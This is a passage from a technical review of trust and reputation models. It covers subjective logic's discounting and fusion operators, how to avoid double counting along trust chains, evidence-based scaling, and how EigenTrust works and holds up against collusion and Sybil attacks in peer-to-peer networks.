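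They also prove that a derived opinion is a weighted sum of beta distributions, with one curve for each record that Bob might really have. For the random liar, the sum reduces to the curve for the record Bob reports, weighted by his chance of being honest, and a flat curve with the remaining weight. Such a sum is a beta distribution only if Bob always lies or always tells the truth. Subjective logic turns every result into a single opinion, which corresponds to a single beta distribution. Muller and Schweitzer conclude that subjective logic and two other trust models, TRAVOS and CertainTrust, fall outside the family of models that correctly extend the beta distribution to chains.

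How much this matters depends on what Alice does with the answer. Her average score in the game depends only on the expected value, so for a single chain the right operator leads her to the right choice. But a correct average can hide a serious risk. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is 90% likely to be honest, and he reports 1,000 successes with Eric and no failures. If liars invent records at random, there is a 10% chance that the report is worthless, in which case Eric has a 50% chance of having an integrity below 0.5. The overall chance that he fails more often than he succeeds is therefore about 5%. The base-rate-sensitive operator gives the correct expected value, 0.95, but its single curve implies a chance of about one in 400,000. This difference would matter if Alice were deciding whether to trust Eric with her life savings.

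Keeping the weighted sum also helps Alice use what she already knows about Eric. Suppose she has had ten good dealings with him and no bad ones, and Bob, whom she considers 80% likely to be honest, reports two successes and eight failures. Muller and Schweitzer prove that she doesn't have to reassess Bob's report in light of her own experience before using it. She can work out an opinion from his report alone, multiply that curve by the curve for her own experience, and rescale the result. The multiplication also updates the weights. In this example, if liars invent random records, the chance that Bob's report is honest falls from 80% to below 1%.

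Subjective logic could adopt this approach by storing a weighted list of opinions instead of a single one. Combining two lists would then mean pairing every opinion in the first with every opinion in the second, so two lists of ten would produce a list of a hundred. Subjective logic would also no longer summarise trust in three numbers and a base rate, a convenience that is much of its appeal.

### Whether any model can be fully consistent

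*On Beta Models with Trust Chains* leaves open whether a better-designed model would avoid such trouble. A later paper, *A Difficulty in Trust Modelling*, argues that no model can satisfy everything designers want. It assumes that Alice considers various behaviours possible and believes in some more than others. Each behaviour gives the probability of each action in each situation. When Alice sees Eric do something, she should shift her belief towards the behaviours that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. A trust model is "belief-consistent" if its values could come from beliefs updated in this way.

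The paper's first result concerns models that store a trust value without any measure of uncertainty. If Alice trusts Eric at least as much as Dana, the same new evidence about both should not put Dana ahead, but in these models it easily can. Under the beta distribution, fifty-one good and forty-nine bad experiences with Eric give him an expected value of 0.51, while Dana, a newcomer, has 0.5. After ten new good experiences with each, Eric has 0.55 and Dana has 0.92. The paper proves that a belief-consistent model without uncertainty can prevent this only if Alice considers at most two behaviours possible. She might believe, for example, that everyone acts well either 90% or 10% of the time, but then her trust in someone could never rise above 0.9, however well they behaved.

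The main result covers models that do measure uncertainty and that allow both discounting and fusion. It assumes four conditions:

- Alice is most uncertain when she has no evidence.
- Fusing in another opinion never makes her more uncertain.
- The more she trusts a source, the less uncertain she is about its claims.
- The more certain a claim is, the more certain she is after discounting it.

The paper argues that no belief-consistent model can meet all four conditions, apart from a trivial one in which Alice never learns anything. It only sketches the proof, in which many recommenders each tell Alice something different, in such proportions that their reports cancel out. This returns her to maximum uncertainty, although the second condition requires every report to keep her uncertainty below that level.

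This looks more like a reason to drop the second condition than to give up on trust models. The paper names that condition as the best candidate for rejection but defends it on the grounds that uncertainty here reflects the number of observations, which has gone up. That defence is convincing for things Alice sees herself. But a report may be a lie, and when confident reports contradict one another, she learns mainly that some of her sources are unreliable, so it is reasonable for her to become less sure.

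The paper also describes a network of recommendations in which a slight change to one opinion turns the final verdict from very good to very bad, so no approximation can be safe in every network. According to the paper, such a network is unlikely to arise in practice, and good practical models probably exist.

### A comparison by simulation

Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, tested how close the standard operators' results come to the truth in a simulated network, and compared them with four alternative discounting operators and a new fusion rule. They wanted discounting to meet three requirements. If Bob is certain that a claim is true, Alice's opinion of the claim should equal her opinion of Bob. If Bob is completely uncertain, Alice should be too. Her belief in the claim should never exceed her belief in Bob.

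The standard operator meets the second and third requirements but not the first, which is debatable. If Alice's opinion of Bob is (0.1, 0.9, 0) and he firmly asserts something, the first requirement means her disbelief in it should be 0.9. That makes sense if Bob reverses the truth, but not if he is ignorant or careless.

The four alternatives meet all three requirements. An anonymous referee suggested the simplest, which Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge is flawed because a firm denial from Bob makes Alice disbelieve the claim completely, however little she trusts him. They devised the other three, representing opinions as points in a triangle with corners for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. These three operators move Bob's opinion into the part of the triangle where belief is no greater than Alice's belief in Bob, and differ in how much of that part they use.

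Each simulated network had fifty agents, and each agent had a random probability of answering truthfully. Depending on the run, each agent had a 5% to 25% chance of a link to any other agent. Agents first formed opinions of their contacts by asking each of them between 2 and 29 test questions with known answers. One agent then explored the network, asking its contacts whom they knew and what they thought of them. An agent that lied gave a random opinion. The explorer discounted and fused the answers, then questioned the newly discovered agents, repeating the process until it found no more.

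For each agent, Cerutti and colleagues compared the explorer's final opinion with an ideal one, (p, 1 − p, 0), where p was the agent's true probability of answering truthfully. They measured the error as both the difference in expected value and the straight-line distance between the two opinions. They calculated the advantage in the table by ranking the differences between paired errors. It would be +100% if the new operators had always been closer to the ideal, and −100% if Jøsang's had.

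| New discounting operator | Median error in expected value, new and Jøsang's | Advantage of new | Median distance, new and Jøsang's | Advantage of new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, widest range | 0.141 and 0.144 | +5% | 0.415 and 0.585 | +56% |
| Simplest | 0.156 and 0.155 | −5% | 0.454 and 0.608 | +54% |
| Geometric, raising uncertainty | 0.143 and 0.142 | −8% | 0.457 and 0.584 | +45% |
| Geometric, nearest to full uncertainty | 0.163 and 0.145 | −19% | 0.607 and 0.593 | −14% |

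The choice of operator makes little difference to the expected value. Even the best new operator reduces the median error by only 0.003. The reductions in distance from the ideal opinion are much larger, but that opinion contains no uncertainty, so this measure penalises an explorer for expressing uncertainty even when it has very little evidence. Cerutti and colleagues also replaced Jøsang's fusion rule with their own in every comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from discounting. Since the liars answered at random, the results may not apply to a network where liars try to promote one another.

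### Advice as evidence

Before Muller and Schweitzer's 2013 proof, Jøsang had conceded that simple formulas for transitivity predict human trust poorly. In 2012, Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh proposed an alternative that replaces Alice's single opinion of Bob with two conditional opinions of the target, one she would hold if Bob's recommendation were positive and one she would hold if it were negative. The result lies between the two, depending on how positive his recommendation is.

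All three 2006 operators are special cases. If Alice holds (0.9, 0, 0.1) after praise and (0, 0.9, 0.1) after criticism, the result is the same as standard discounting with a belief of 0.9 in Bob. Counting praise against the target and criticism in its favour gives the opposite-belief operator. Alice can also use pairs that no earlier operator allowed. If she thinks Bob praises too freely, she might hold (0, 1, 0) after criticism, accepting it fully, but (0.5, 0.5, 0) after praise, giving belief and disbelief equal weight.

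Another of their examples separates honesty from ability. Alice asks Bob, a financial adviser, about an investment, and uses his answer to form an opinion on whether he privately thinks well of it. If he recommends it, he may only want the commission, so her opinion is (0, 0, 1). If he advises against it, he probably means it, so her opinion is (0, 1, 0). If he says he doesn't know, he may be unsure, or he may like the product but earn no commission on it, so her opinion is (0.5, 0, 0.5). She also doubts his skill, so her opinion that the product is good would be only (0.5, 0, 0.5) if she knew he liked it and (0, 0.5, 0.5) if she knew he didn't. When she combines the two steps, she learns nothing from his praise, gets (0, 0.5, 0.5) from his criticism, and counts his "don't know" slightly in the product's favour, a pattern that no single value for her trust in Bob could produce.

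The method needs care with base rates. Alice can observe how often an adviser praises good garages and how often he praises bad ones, but she needs to know how often the garages he praises are good. In the earlier example, where Bob praises 90% of good garages and 20% of bad ones, his praise raises the probability that a garage is good from 0.5 to 0.82. If only one garage in ten is good, the same praise raises it from 0.1 to only 0.33. An adviser who served Alice well in a town full of good garages could therefore mislead her in a town with fewer, even if he praises good and bad garages at the same rates as before.

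Asking for conditional opinions makes Alice state how she expects Bob to go wrong, and Muller and Schweitzer show that she can't avoid this kind of assumption. But the result is still a single opinion, so their objection to its shape applies here too. Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh acknowledge that the method also assumes a very rational decision-maker. Alice has to supply at least two opinions for every adviser, and a base rate for every kind of target, before she can use any advice.

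## Combining several chains without counting evidence twice

Alice can often ask more than one adviser, and combining several chains can restore much of the trust lost to discounting. Under the product rule, a chain of five links at 0.9 gives a trust value of 0.59. Three such chains with no link in common give a combined value of 0.93, more than a single direct link of 0.9.

### Two ways to add chains together

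The figure of 0.93 comes from a rule called noisy-OR. It assumes that each chain either proves the claim or contributes nothing, so Alice lacks proof only if every chain fails. If the chains fail independently and hold with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one holds is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For two chains this equals p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, which Jøsang lists as the probabilistic counterpart of the logical "or". Maurer's two separate paths to Frank's key combine in the same way. However, noisy-OR cannot represent negative opinions, because even a chain with a value of only 0.1 raises the total a little, and no chain can lower it.

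Subjective logic's fusion operator allows for criticism because it adds up the experiences behind the opinions. If one chain gives Alice the equivalent of r₁ good and s₁ bad experiences with Eric, and another gives her r₂ and s₂, she forms the opinion that r₁ + r₂ good and s₁ + s₂ bad experiences would support. Written in terms of the two opinions, with k = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂, the result is:

- b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/k
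- d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁)/k
- u = u₁u₂/k

The formula multiplies each opinion's belief by the other's uncertainty, so the less uncertain opinion counts for more. In *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, Jøsang and Bhuiyan (2008) fuse two chains, each made of two links at (0.9, 0, 0.1). Discounting reduces each chain to (0.81, 0, 0.19), and fusing them gives (0.895, 0, 0.105), almost the value of one direct link. If one chain had carried equally strong disbelief, (0, 0.81, 0.19), the result would be (0.4475, 0.4475, 0.105). Alice's belief and disbelief about Eric would then be equal, but her uncertainty would be the same as if the chains had agreed.

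Both rules require the chains to be independent. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still describes subjective logic's rule as an operator for independent opinions.

### When chains share a link

Jøsang, Hayward and Pope (2006), in *Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, work through a network in which two routes lead to Claire and only one link leads from her to Eric. Alice trusts Bob and David as advisers, both of them vouch for Claire, and Claire recommends Eric. Every link is (0.9, 0, 0.1) except David's opinion of Claire, which is (0.3, 0, 0.7). Alice's opinion of Eric takes three steps:

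1. Discounting gives her an opinion of Claire of (0.81, 0, 0.19) through Bob and (0.27, 0, 0.73) through David.
2. Fusing the two gives (0.82, 0, 0.18).
3. Discounting Claire's opinion of Eric by this result gives (0.74, 0, 0.26).

Alice could instead follow each chain to Eric and then fuse the results, which gives (0.75, 0, 0.25). This is wrong because it counts Claire's experience with Eric twice, as though two people had used his garage.

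The error is small here but grows with the number of routes. Suppose ten friends vouch for Claire, and every link is (0.9, 0, 0.1). Fusing the ten complete chains gives Alice the equivalent of about 54 good experiences with Eric. Claire is the only person who has dealt with him, and her opinion is equivalent to only 18. Alice's belief in Eric is then 0.96, higher than Claire's 0.9. If Alice instead fuses the ten opinions of Claire first and uses Claire's opinion of Eric once, her belief is 0.88.

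Noisy-OR has the same problem when every chain passes through one person, as with Zoe in the example from Maurer's model. With two routes to Claire and every link at 0.9, treating the complete chains as independent gives 0.93 instead of the correct 0.87.

To prevent double counting, subjective logic requires a canonical expression, which is a formula in which every link in the network appears exactly once. If AB is Alice's opinion of Bob, and so on, with ⊗ for discounting and ⊕ for fusion, the correct calculation is ((AB ⊗ BC) ⊕ (AD ⊗ DC)) ⊗ CE. Calculating (AB ⊗ BC ⊗ CE) ⊕ (AD ⊗ DC ⊗ CE) instead is incorrect because CE appears twice.

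### Networks that have no canonical expression

Some networks cannot be written as a formula that uses each link only once. Suppose Alice trusts both Bob and Claire as judges of mechanics, Bob and Claire have both used Eric's garage, and Bob also vouches for Claire. Three chains lead from Alice to Eric: one through Bob, one through Claire, and one through Bob and then Claire. Alice's link to Bob belongs to two of them, as does Claire's link to Eric, and no rearrangement of the formula removes both repetitions.

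The original method removes the least certain chain, repeating the step if necessary, until a canonical expression exists. Here Alice would ignore Bob's opinion of Claire. Jøsang and Bhuiyan tested an alternative that keeps every link but divides the evidence behind shared links among the chains, so that each piece counts only once. For example, if Alice has had 18 good experiences with Bob, she might assign 12 to the chain in which he recommends Eric and 6 to the chain in which he vouches for Claire.

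Jøsang and Bhuiyan gave every link the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) and looked for the division of the shared evidence that left Alice least uncertain about Eric. The best division assigned all of it to the two short chains, which gave an uncertainty of 0.105, exactly what Alice gets by dropping Bob's opinion of Claire. Assigning it all to the long chain gave 0.271. They took these results as a strong indication that dropping links does no harm, but acknowledged that they had tried only one set of opinions. Their method also excludes loops, such as Bob and Claire vouching for each other.

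Low uncertainty is a questionable test, since double counting lowers uncertainty too. Probabilities offer a check, because they give an exact answer for this network. If every link independently holds with probability 0.9, Alice can work out the result once on the assumption that Bob's link to Claire holds and once on the assumption that it fails, and then take the weighted average:

| Treatment of Bob's link to Claire | Chance that at least one chain to Eric holds |
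|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.964 |
| Kept, with each link counted once | 0.971 |
| Kept, with all three chains treated as independent | 0.990 |

Bob's recommendation of Claire therefore gives Alice a little evidence. Ignoring it reduces her accuracy less than counting links twice would, and the error is on the cautious side. As in Maurer's model, the computation needed for the exact method can grow exponentially with the number of paths.

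### Bob's experiments with chocolate

The same trouble can arise with a single adviser. In an example from Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, Bob tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities. His experiments on Monday lead him to the opinion (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and separate experiments on Tuesday lead him to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Alice's opinion of Bob as a source is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). She can discount his two reports separately and fuse the results, or Bob can merge his reports first and let her discount the total:

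| Method | Alice's opinion | Equivalent number of experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Discount each report, then fuse | (0.314, 0.341, 0.345) | 3.8 |
| Fuse the reports, then discount | (0.227, 0.324, 0.449) | 2.5 |

Only the lower row is canonical, because the upper one uses Alice's opinion of Bob twice. But the experiments are the same either way, so it is odd that her conclusion depends on whether Bob reports them daily or at the end of the week.

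The gap can be far wider. When Alice's opinion of Bob is (0.9, 0, 0.1) and he reports his 1,000 good experiences with Eric together, they count as fewer than 18 to her, as noted earlier. If he reports them one at a time and she discounts each report separately, they count as about 857. A recommender who knew this could gain influence just by splitting up his reports.

The figure of 18 is a ceiling built into the standard discounting operator. Let Alice have had p₁ good experiences with Bob, and let Bob have had p₂ with Eric, with no bad experiences on either side. Discounting then gives:

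- belief: p₁p₂/[(p₁ + 2)(p₂ + 2)]
- uncertainty: 2(p₁ + p₂ + 2)/[(p₁ + 2)(p₂ + 2)]

The number of good experiences behind an opinion is twice its belief divided by its uncertainty, which here is p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ + 2). This is always less than p₁ and approaches it as p₂ grows. Alice therefore receives less evidence about Eric than she has about Bob, however much Bob knows about Eric.

Škorić and colleagues mistakenly give the limit as a quarter of p₁. Their definitions imply 1/u = 1 + (p + n)/2, where p and n count good and bad experiences, but the derivation uses 1 + 2(p + n). Their numerical results fit the corrected limit. With 10,000 good experiences on every link, the faulty formula would leave about 2,000 after two links, but their program still gives about 2,000 after six.

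If Alice has also had n₁ bad experiences with Bob, the limit becomes 2p₁/(n₁ + 2), which is 3 in the chocolate example. Discounting the reports separately gives 3.8, which exceeds the limit because it applies to each report, not to the total from Bob.

Škorić and colleagues consider the limit counterintuitive because it discards almost all of Bob's evidence even when Alice trusts him highly. But some limit is reasonable, because a one-in-ten chance that Bob makes things up is no smaller when he claims 1,000 experiences than when he claims ten. The stronger objection is that Bob can escape the limit by splitting his evidence into several reports.

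### Scaling the evidence instead

Škorić and colleagues trace the inconsistency to a mismatch between the two operators, since fusion adds evidence while discounting multiplies opinions. Their replacement, evidence-based subjective logic, keeps fusion as it is and makes discounting work on evidence too. Alice accepts a fraction g of Bob's good and bad experiences, where g depends on her opinion of him. If his opinion is (b, d, u), hers becomes:

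(gb, gd, u)/(gb + gd + u)

The choice of g is left open. It could be Alice's belief in Bob, the square root of that belief, or her expected value for him. Using the expected value would give a stranger the benefit of the doubt.

With g equal to belief, Alice accepts 60% of Bob's evidence about chocolate and arrives at (0.36, 0.51, 0.13), whether he reports it all together or in parts. The rule is distributive here, so taking 60% of each report and adding the results is the same as taking 60% of the total. Alice's opinion of Bob now only sets the fraction and adds no evidence of its own, so using it twice does not count any evidence twice.

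This approach can also be applied to networks of any shape. To work out how far she trusts someone, Alice adds her own evidence about that person to a fraction of everyone else's, and her trust in each source sets the fraction. If Bob and Claire vouch for each other, her trust in each depends on her trust in the other, so she starts from her direct opinions and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. Her evidence about a person can never exceed the total that everyone has about them, so a loop cannot inflate trust without limit. However, this cap does not guarantee that the numbers will settle in every network.

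In exchange, the rule loses associativity, so a chain's result depends on which end the calculation starts from. If each of three links is (0.9, 0, 0.1) and g equals belief, Alice's final belief is 0.889 when she first works out her trust in the last recommender, and 0.879 when she starts from the target and works back. Škorić and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because evidence flows along a chain in a definite direction. They start from Alice's end where everyone publishes their opinions, and from the target where opinions pass only from person to person.

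They also examine a version in which g is proportional to the number of Alice's good experiences with Bob. This restores associativity, but it ignores her bad experiences. It also requires a preset limit on how many good experiences anyone can have.

More seriously, this rule can violate the ceiling rule, the requirement proposed by Cerutti and colleagues that derived belief should not exceed belief in the source. If Alice's belief in Bob is 0.5 and Bob has had 18 good experiences with Eric, she accepts nine of them, and her belief in Eric is 0.82. If her belief in Bob is only 0.1 because he is a proven liar, and he claims 1,000 good experiences, she accepts 100 and her belief in Eric is 0.98. Under the standard operator, it could never exceed 0.1. Škorić and colleagues acknowledge the violation but reply that full belief stands for infinite evidence, and any fraction of an infinite amount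 is still infinite. The arithmetic is consistent, but the rule treats Bob's claims as a reduced amount of real evidence, when he may have invented them.

### How the two operators compare in tests

Škorić and colleagues first tried the operators on an artificial network of seven users, in which only user 7 has evidence about a claim and user 1 wants to know whether it is true. They raised user 7's bad experiences from 90 to 900 while leaving the good ones at 10. In a further test, every link had 10,000 good experiences. The table shows how much evidence reached user 1:

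| Method | 10 good, 90 bad | 10 good, 900 bad | 10,000 good on every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard operator, with shared links counted repeatedly | 0.065 good, 0.582 bad | 0.007 good, 0.655 bad | 2,764 good |
| Standard operator, with one link dropped | 0.032 good, 0.284 bad | 0.004 good, 0.319 bad | 1,999 good |
| Scaling by belief | 4.2 good, 37.5 bad | 4.2 good, 374.9 bad | 9,998 good |
| Scaling by the square root of belief | 6.5 good, 58.1 bad | 6.5 good, 580.9 bad | 9,999 good |

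When user 7's bad experiences increase tenfold, the scaling rules pass on ten times as many. The standard operator passes on only slightly more, and it also passes on fewer good experiences, even though the number of good experiences user 7 has had hasn't changed.

The same test shows how easily a weak link can lose its effect under scaling. In the first two columns, 300 of user 1's 700 experiences with user 2 were bad, and user 2 has had only 15 experiences with user 3, five of them bad. Scaling by belief gives user 1 a belief of 0.54 in user 3. But user 3 reports 500 good experiences with user 4, which raises user 1's belief in user 4 to 0.99. From there on, the doubts about users 2 and 3 have almost no effect, and the result would be the same if user 3 had invented those 500 experiences.

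The other test used records of 44,796 interactions among 10,364 nodes in Tribler, a file-sharing program. Škorić and colleagues counted uploads in a user's favour and downloads against them, and grouped the nodes into 200 clusters to make the calculation practical. Scaling by belief converged after 47 rounds and scaling by the square root after 24. The standard operator had not met their stopping rule after 1,000 rounds, but the remaining changes across all opinions totalled only about 10⁻⁸, too little for any user to notice.

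Scaling also spread more evidence through the Tribler network, which Škorić and colleagues count in its favour. But more evidence helps only if it is genuine, and they had no independent record of who was trustworthy. They say that such experiments cannot prove which approach is right, and they left attacks such as slander and self-promotion for later work. The scaling rule looks like the better choice for a network with many loops and honest users. Where recommenders may lie about how much they know, the standard operator's limit is worth keeping, provided that Alice merges each person's reports before discounting them.

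### Ten people and one rumour

All these methods prevent double counting only where the network shows that chains overlap. Two chains can have no link in common and still carry the same evidence. For example, several friends may agree about tomorrow's weather only because they all heard the same forecast.

Suppose ten people tell Alice that Eric is a good mechanic, and she gives each report a 0.3 chance of being well founded. Noisy-OR puts the chance that at least one is well founded at 0.97. But if all ten are repeating one rumour, the chance should stay at 0.3, because the extra reports only confirm that the rumour exists. The same applies when one person reports under ten false names.

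Reports can also overlap partly, for example when several customers have used Eric's garage but have also read the same review. If every pair of reports has errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten reports are as accurate as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports can be more accurate than two independent ones. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' axiom that reports from one source should produce no more trust than independent reports, but the axiom doesn't determine how much less overlapping reports should count.

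Subjective logic has a separate operator, averaging fusion, for opinions that rest on the same evidence. It adds up the experiences and divides by the number of sources, so ten copies of one opinion produce that same opinion. *PaTAS* also uses different fusion operators depending on whether its sources are correlated or independent. Whoever combines the opinions still has to know which case applies, because the opinions don't show whether their evidence overlaps. Alice would receive the same numbers from ten people who each had 18 good experiences with Eric as from ten people who had all heard about the same 18.

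Alice can ask each of them how they know. If they pass on the observations themselves, such as the date of each repair and whose car it was, she can recognise duplicates and count each repair once. This works less well with people who have forgotten where they heard something, and not at all with people who lie about it. If she cannot find out how they know, she can treat the ten as a single witness. This keeps her from counting one rumour ten times, but if they had all used the garage separately, she discards nine tenths of their evidence.

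## EigenTrust: reputation as a flow of trust, and how it is manipulated

Tracing recommendations to their sources is practical when ten people recommend a garage, but harder in a file-sharing network, where thousands of strangers may have rated one another and the chains of recommendation cross and loop. EigenTrust instead lets a fixed amount of trust flow from peer to peer along the ratings. A peer's reputation is the share of trust that settles on it. Kamvar and colleagues designed EigenTrust to counter peers that answered almost any search with a fake file. It rates peers instead of files because one malicious peer can produce an unlimited supply of fakes.

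### From ratings to scores

The calculation has five steps:

1. After each download, a peer records +1 if the file was genuine and −1 if it was fake or the download broke off. The sum of peer i's ratings of peer j is sᵢⱼ.
2. Negative sums become zero.
3. Each peer divides its remaining sums by their total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Peer i's share for peer j is cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0)/Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).
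4. Each peer asks the peers it trusts about others, and weights their answers by its trust in them. This makes peer i's trust in peer k equal to Σⱼ cᵢⱼcⱼₖ.
5. The peer then asks friends of friends, their friends, and so on until the answers stop changing.

Suppose Alice has had eight good downloads and two bad ones from Bob, two good ones from Dana, and one good and four bad from Frank. Her sums are 6, 2 and −3, so her shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If Bob gives Gina a share of 0.4 and Dana gives her 0.8, Alice's trust in Gina is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Without the third step, Bob could claim a million good downloads from Gina and outweigh everyone else's ratings.

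The matrix C contains all the shares, and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying a list of scores by Cᵀ passes each peer's trust on to the peers it has rated. If cᵢ is the list of peer i's own shares, asking friends gives Cᵀcᵢ, asking friends of friends gives (Cᵀ)²cᵢ, and so on. In a well-connected network, the result eventually stops depending on who asked. It is then the principal left eigenvector of C, a list of scores that another round of asking leaves unchanged. EigenTrust is named after this eigenvector. A peer's score is also the fraction of time a visitor would spend there if they chose each next peer at random, with probabilities given by the current peer's shares.

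Kamvar and colleagues then add pre-trusted peers, such as the designers of the network and its first few members, who have little reason to wreck what they built. The list p divides one unit of trust among them. The calculation starts from p, and a peer with no positive ratings to give hands its trust to the pre-trusted peers. At every step, a fraction a of all trust, the restart weight, also returns to them. The final scores t satisfy:

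t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. The peers can share the work because calculating one peer's score requires only reports from those that have downloaded from it. A peer that calculated its own score could lie about it, so the secure version assigns the calculation to several other peers, called score managers, which are selected by a mathematical function of the peer's identifier. If the score managers disagree, a majority vote settles the score.

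### Where the decay comes from

Trust does not shrink when it passes through C, because every peer passes on everything it receives. The decay comes entirely from the restart weight. Substituting the formula into itself again and again gives:

t = a Σₖ (1 − a)ᵏ(Cᵀ)ᵏp, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The term for k is the trust that has travelled k hops from the pre-trusted peers, weighted by (1 − a)ᵏ. With a = 0.2, trust falls to 0.8 of its original amount after one hop, 0.64 after two and about 0.11 after ten.

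Consider a ring of four peers in which P is pre-trusted and trusts only A, A trusts only B, B trusts only M, and M trusts only P:

| Peer | Hops from P | Score with a = 0.2 | Score with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.339 | 0.25 |
| A | 1 | 0.271 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.217 | 0.25 |
| M | 3 | 0.173 | 0.25 |

With a = 0.2, P gets 0.2 directly, about 0.082 (0.2 × 0.8⁴) from trust that has gone round the ring once, and smaller amounts from later circuits. Each of the others scores 0.8 times as much as the peer before it. With a = 0, another round leaves the scores unchanged only if all four are equal, so distance from P makes no difference. A calculation that started with all the trust at P would not reach those equal scores, because the whole unit would keep circling. Any restart weight above 0 and below 1 prevents this.

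EigenTrust removes the same fraction of trust at every hop, whereas the product rule removes more when a link is weak and none when it is perfect. If A's only positive experience was one good download from B, A gives B its full unit of trust, just as it would after a thousand good downloads. The restart weight therefore reduces trust with distance from the pre-trusted peers, regardless of how reliable the intermediaries are.

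The ceiling rule does not hold for the final scores either. Suppose P divides its trust equally between A and B, both of them trust only M, and M trusts only P. With a = 0.2, A and B score 0.164 each, while M scores 0.262 although it is further from P. Trust is discounted along each route, but M scores higher because it receives trust from both A and B. EigenTrust performs discounting and fusion in one calculation, so a score does not show how much each contributed.

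### What a score leaves out

Since all the scores add up to 1, the average score falls as the network grows. A score of 0.001 is average among 1,000 peers but only a hundredth of the average among ten. A peer can use the scores to choose between two sources, but it can't set a fixed standard and refuse every source below it. If all the available sources are bad, the least bad one still ranks highest.

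The scores also don't show how much evidence they are based on. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* treats this as the main weakness of this family of methods, which subjective logic avoids.

Because EigenTrust treats strangers and known cheats alike, a cheat can't raise its score by returning under a new name. But this also discards warnings. If a hundred peers have had bad downloads from Frank and one has had a good one, Frank's score comes entirely from that one peer. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that each peer could mix the global scores with its own shares, so that a peer Frank has cheated is less likely to choose him again. Other peers still don't receive its warning. Other systems use negative ratings, which have their own problems.

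The assumption that peers who supply genuine files also rate others honestly causes the most trouble under attack.

### The 2003 simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested these weaknesses in small simulated networks, most with about 60 honest peers and three pre-trusted ones. The conditions favoured the attackers. On joining, malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected peers, while ordinary honest peers started with only two neighbours. Honest peers also sent fake files by mistake 5% of the time. The researchers averaged the results over several runs of each experiment.

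The first design question was how a peer should use the scores to choose a download source. In a network of 20 honest peers, always downloading from the highest scorer concentrated requests on one peer. Its score rose as it served more files, until it was on course to serve nearly every request it could answer. A different peer came to dominate in each run, so the outcome depended largely on luck. Choosing sources at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, spread the load much better, and the busiest peer in the example served 8% of requests. This method also gave a 10% chance of choosing a peer with a score of zero, because newcomers would otherwise never be able to prove themselves.

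The main experiments used the second method against four kinds of attack:

| What the malicious peers do | Their number | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Send only fakes, each acting alone | Up to 70% of peers | About 10% of downloads are fakes |
| Send only fakes, and rate one another highly in a ring | Up to 70% of peers | About 10% of downloads are fakes |
| Form the same ring, but send some genuine files | 20 of 73 peers | At worst, 28% of downloads are fakes |
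| Divide into spies that send genuine files and partners that send fakes | 40 of 103 peers | About 5,000 fake downloads for 500 genuine uploads |

When a ring of attackers made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fakes without EigenTrust, compared with about 10% with it. Some of the remaining fakes were honest peers' mistakes. This large improvement depended on the pre-trusted peers. When the researchers left them out, forming a ring greatly raised the attackers' scores.

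The third attack did the most damage when half the attackers' files were genuine. Peers that send more fakes than genuine files eventually lose their positive ratings, while those that send mostly genuine files help the network. The fourth attack avoids this trade-off by using spies that never send a fake, so their scores stay high, and that give all their trust to their partners. For the same 500 genuine uploads, this attack produced about twice as many fake downloads as the third.

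The 70% figure comes from simulations that assumed the score managers reported every score correctly. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a collective with more than 40% of the peers could influence the majority votes that protect the scores. The results therefore show that the formula withstands a hostile majority when every pre-trusted peer is honest and some other mechanism ensures that the scores are calculated and reported correctly.

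The EigenTrust paper also describes an attack that the algorithm does not address. A peer sends a virus once in every hundred downloads and the correct file the other 99 times. If one peer made all hundred downloads, it would rate the sender +98, because each correct file adds one point and a virus subtracts only one, the same as a broken file. EigenTrust is therefore much better suited to networks where a bad file wastes a few minutes than to those where a single failure is a disaster.

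### One attacker, many names

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to raise its own standing. Kamvar and colleagues discuss this attack but do not simulate it. In their example, an attacker enters thousands of peers into the network. Whenever one of them gets a request, it sends a fake file, disconnects and returns under a new name. The attacker's peers soon make up most of those with a score of zero, so they receive most of the 10% of downloads set aside for newcomers.

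John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* showed that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under assumptions he calls extreme and unrealistic, such as every participant having equal resources. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still traces the vulnerability of these networks to the lack of admission control and of any trusted authority.

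Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that if a system can't keep false identities out, no symmetric reputation function can make them useless. A function is symmetric if a peer's score depends only on the peer's position in the network of ratings, so renaming the peers doesn't change their scores. EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers is symmetric.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Personalized Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2010) describes a copying attack that shows why symmetric reputation functions are vulnerable to false identities. Suppose peer M scores lower than peer P. M invents a false peer for every real one and makes the false peers rate one another exactly as the real ones do. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function has to give the false P the same score as the real P, since only their names differ. M therefore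 controls an identity that scores as high as the real P, without persuading any honest peer to rate it.

According to Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016), no symmetric function can protect its ranking from this attack, even if each attacker may add only one false identity.

### How a starting point limits the damage

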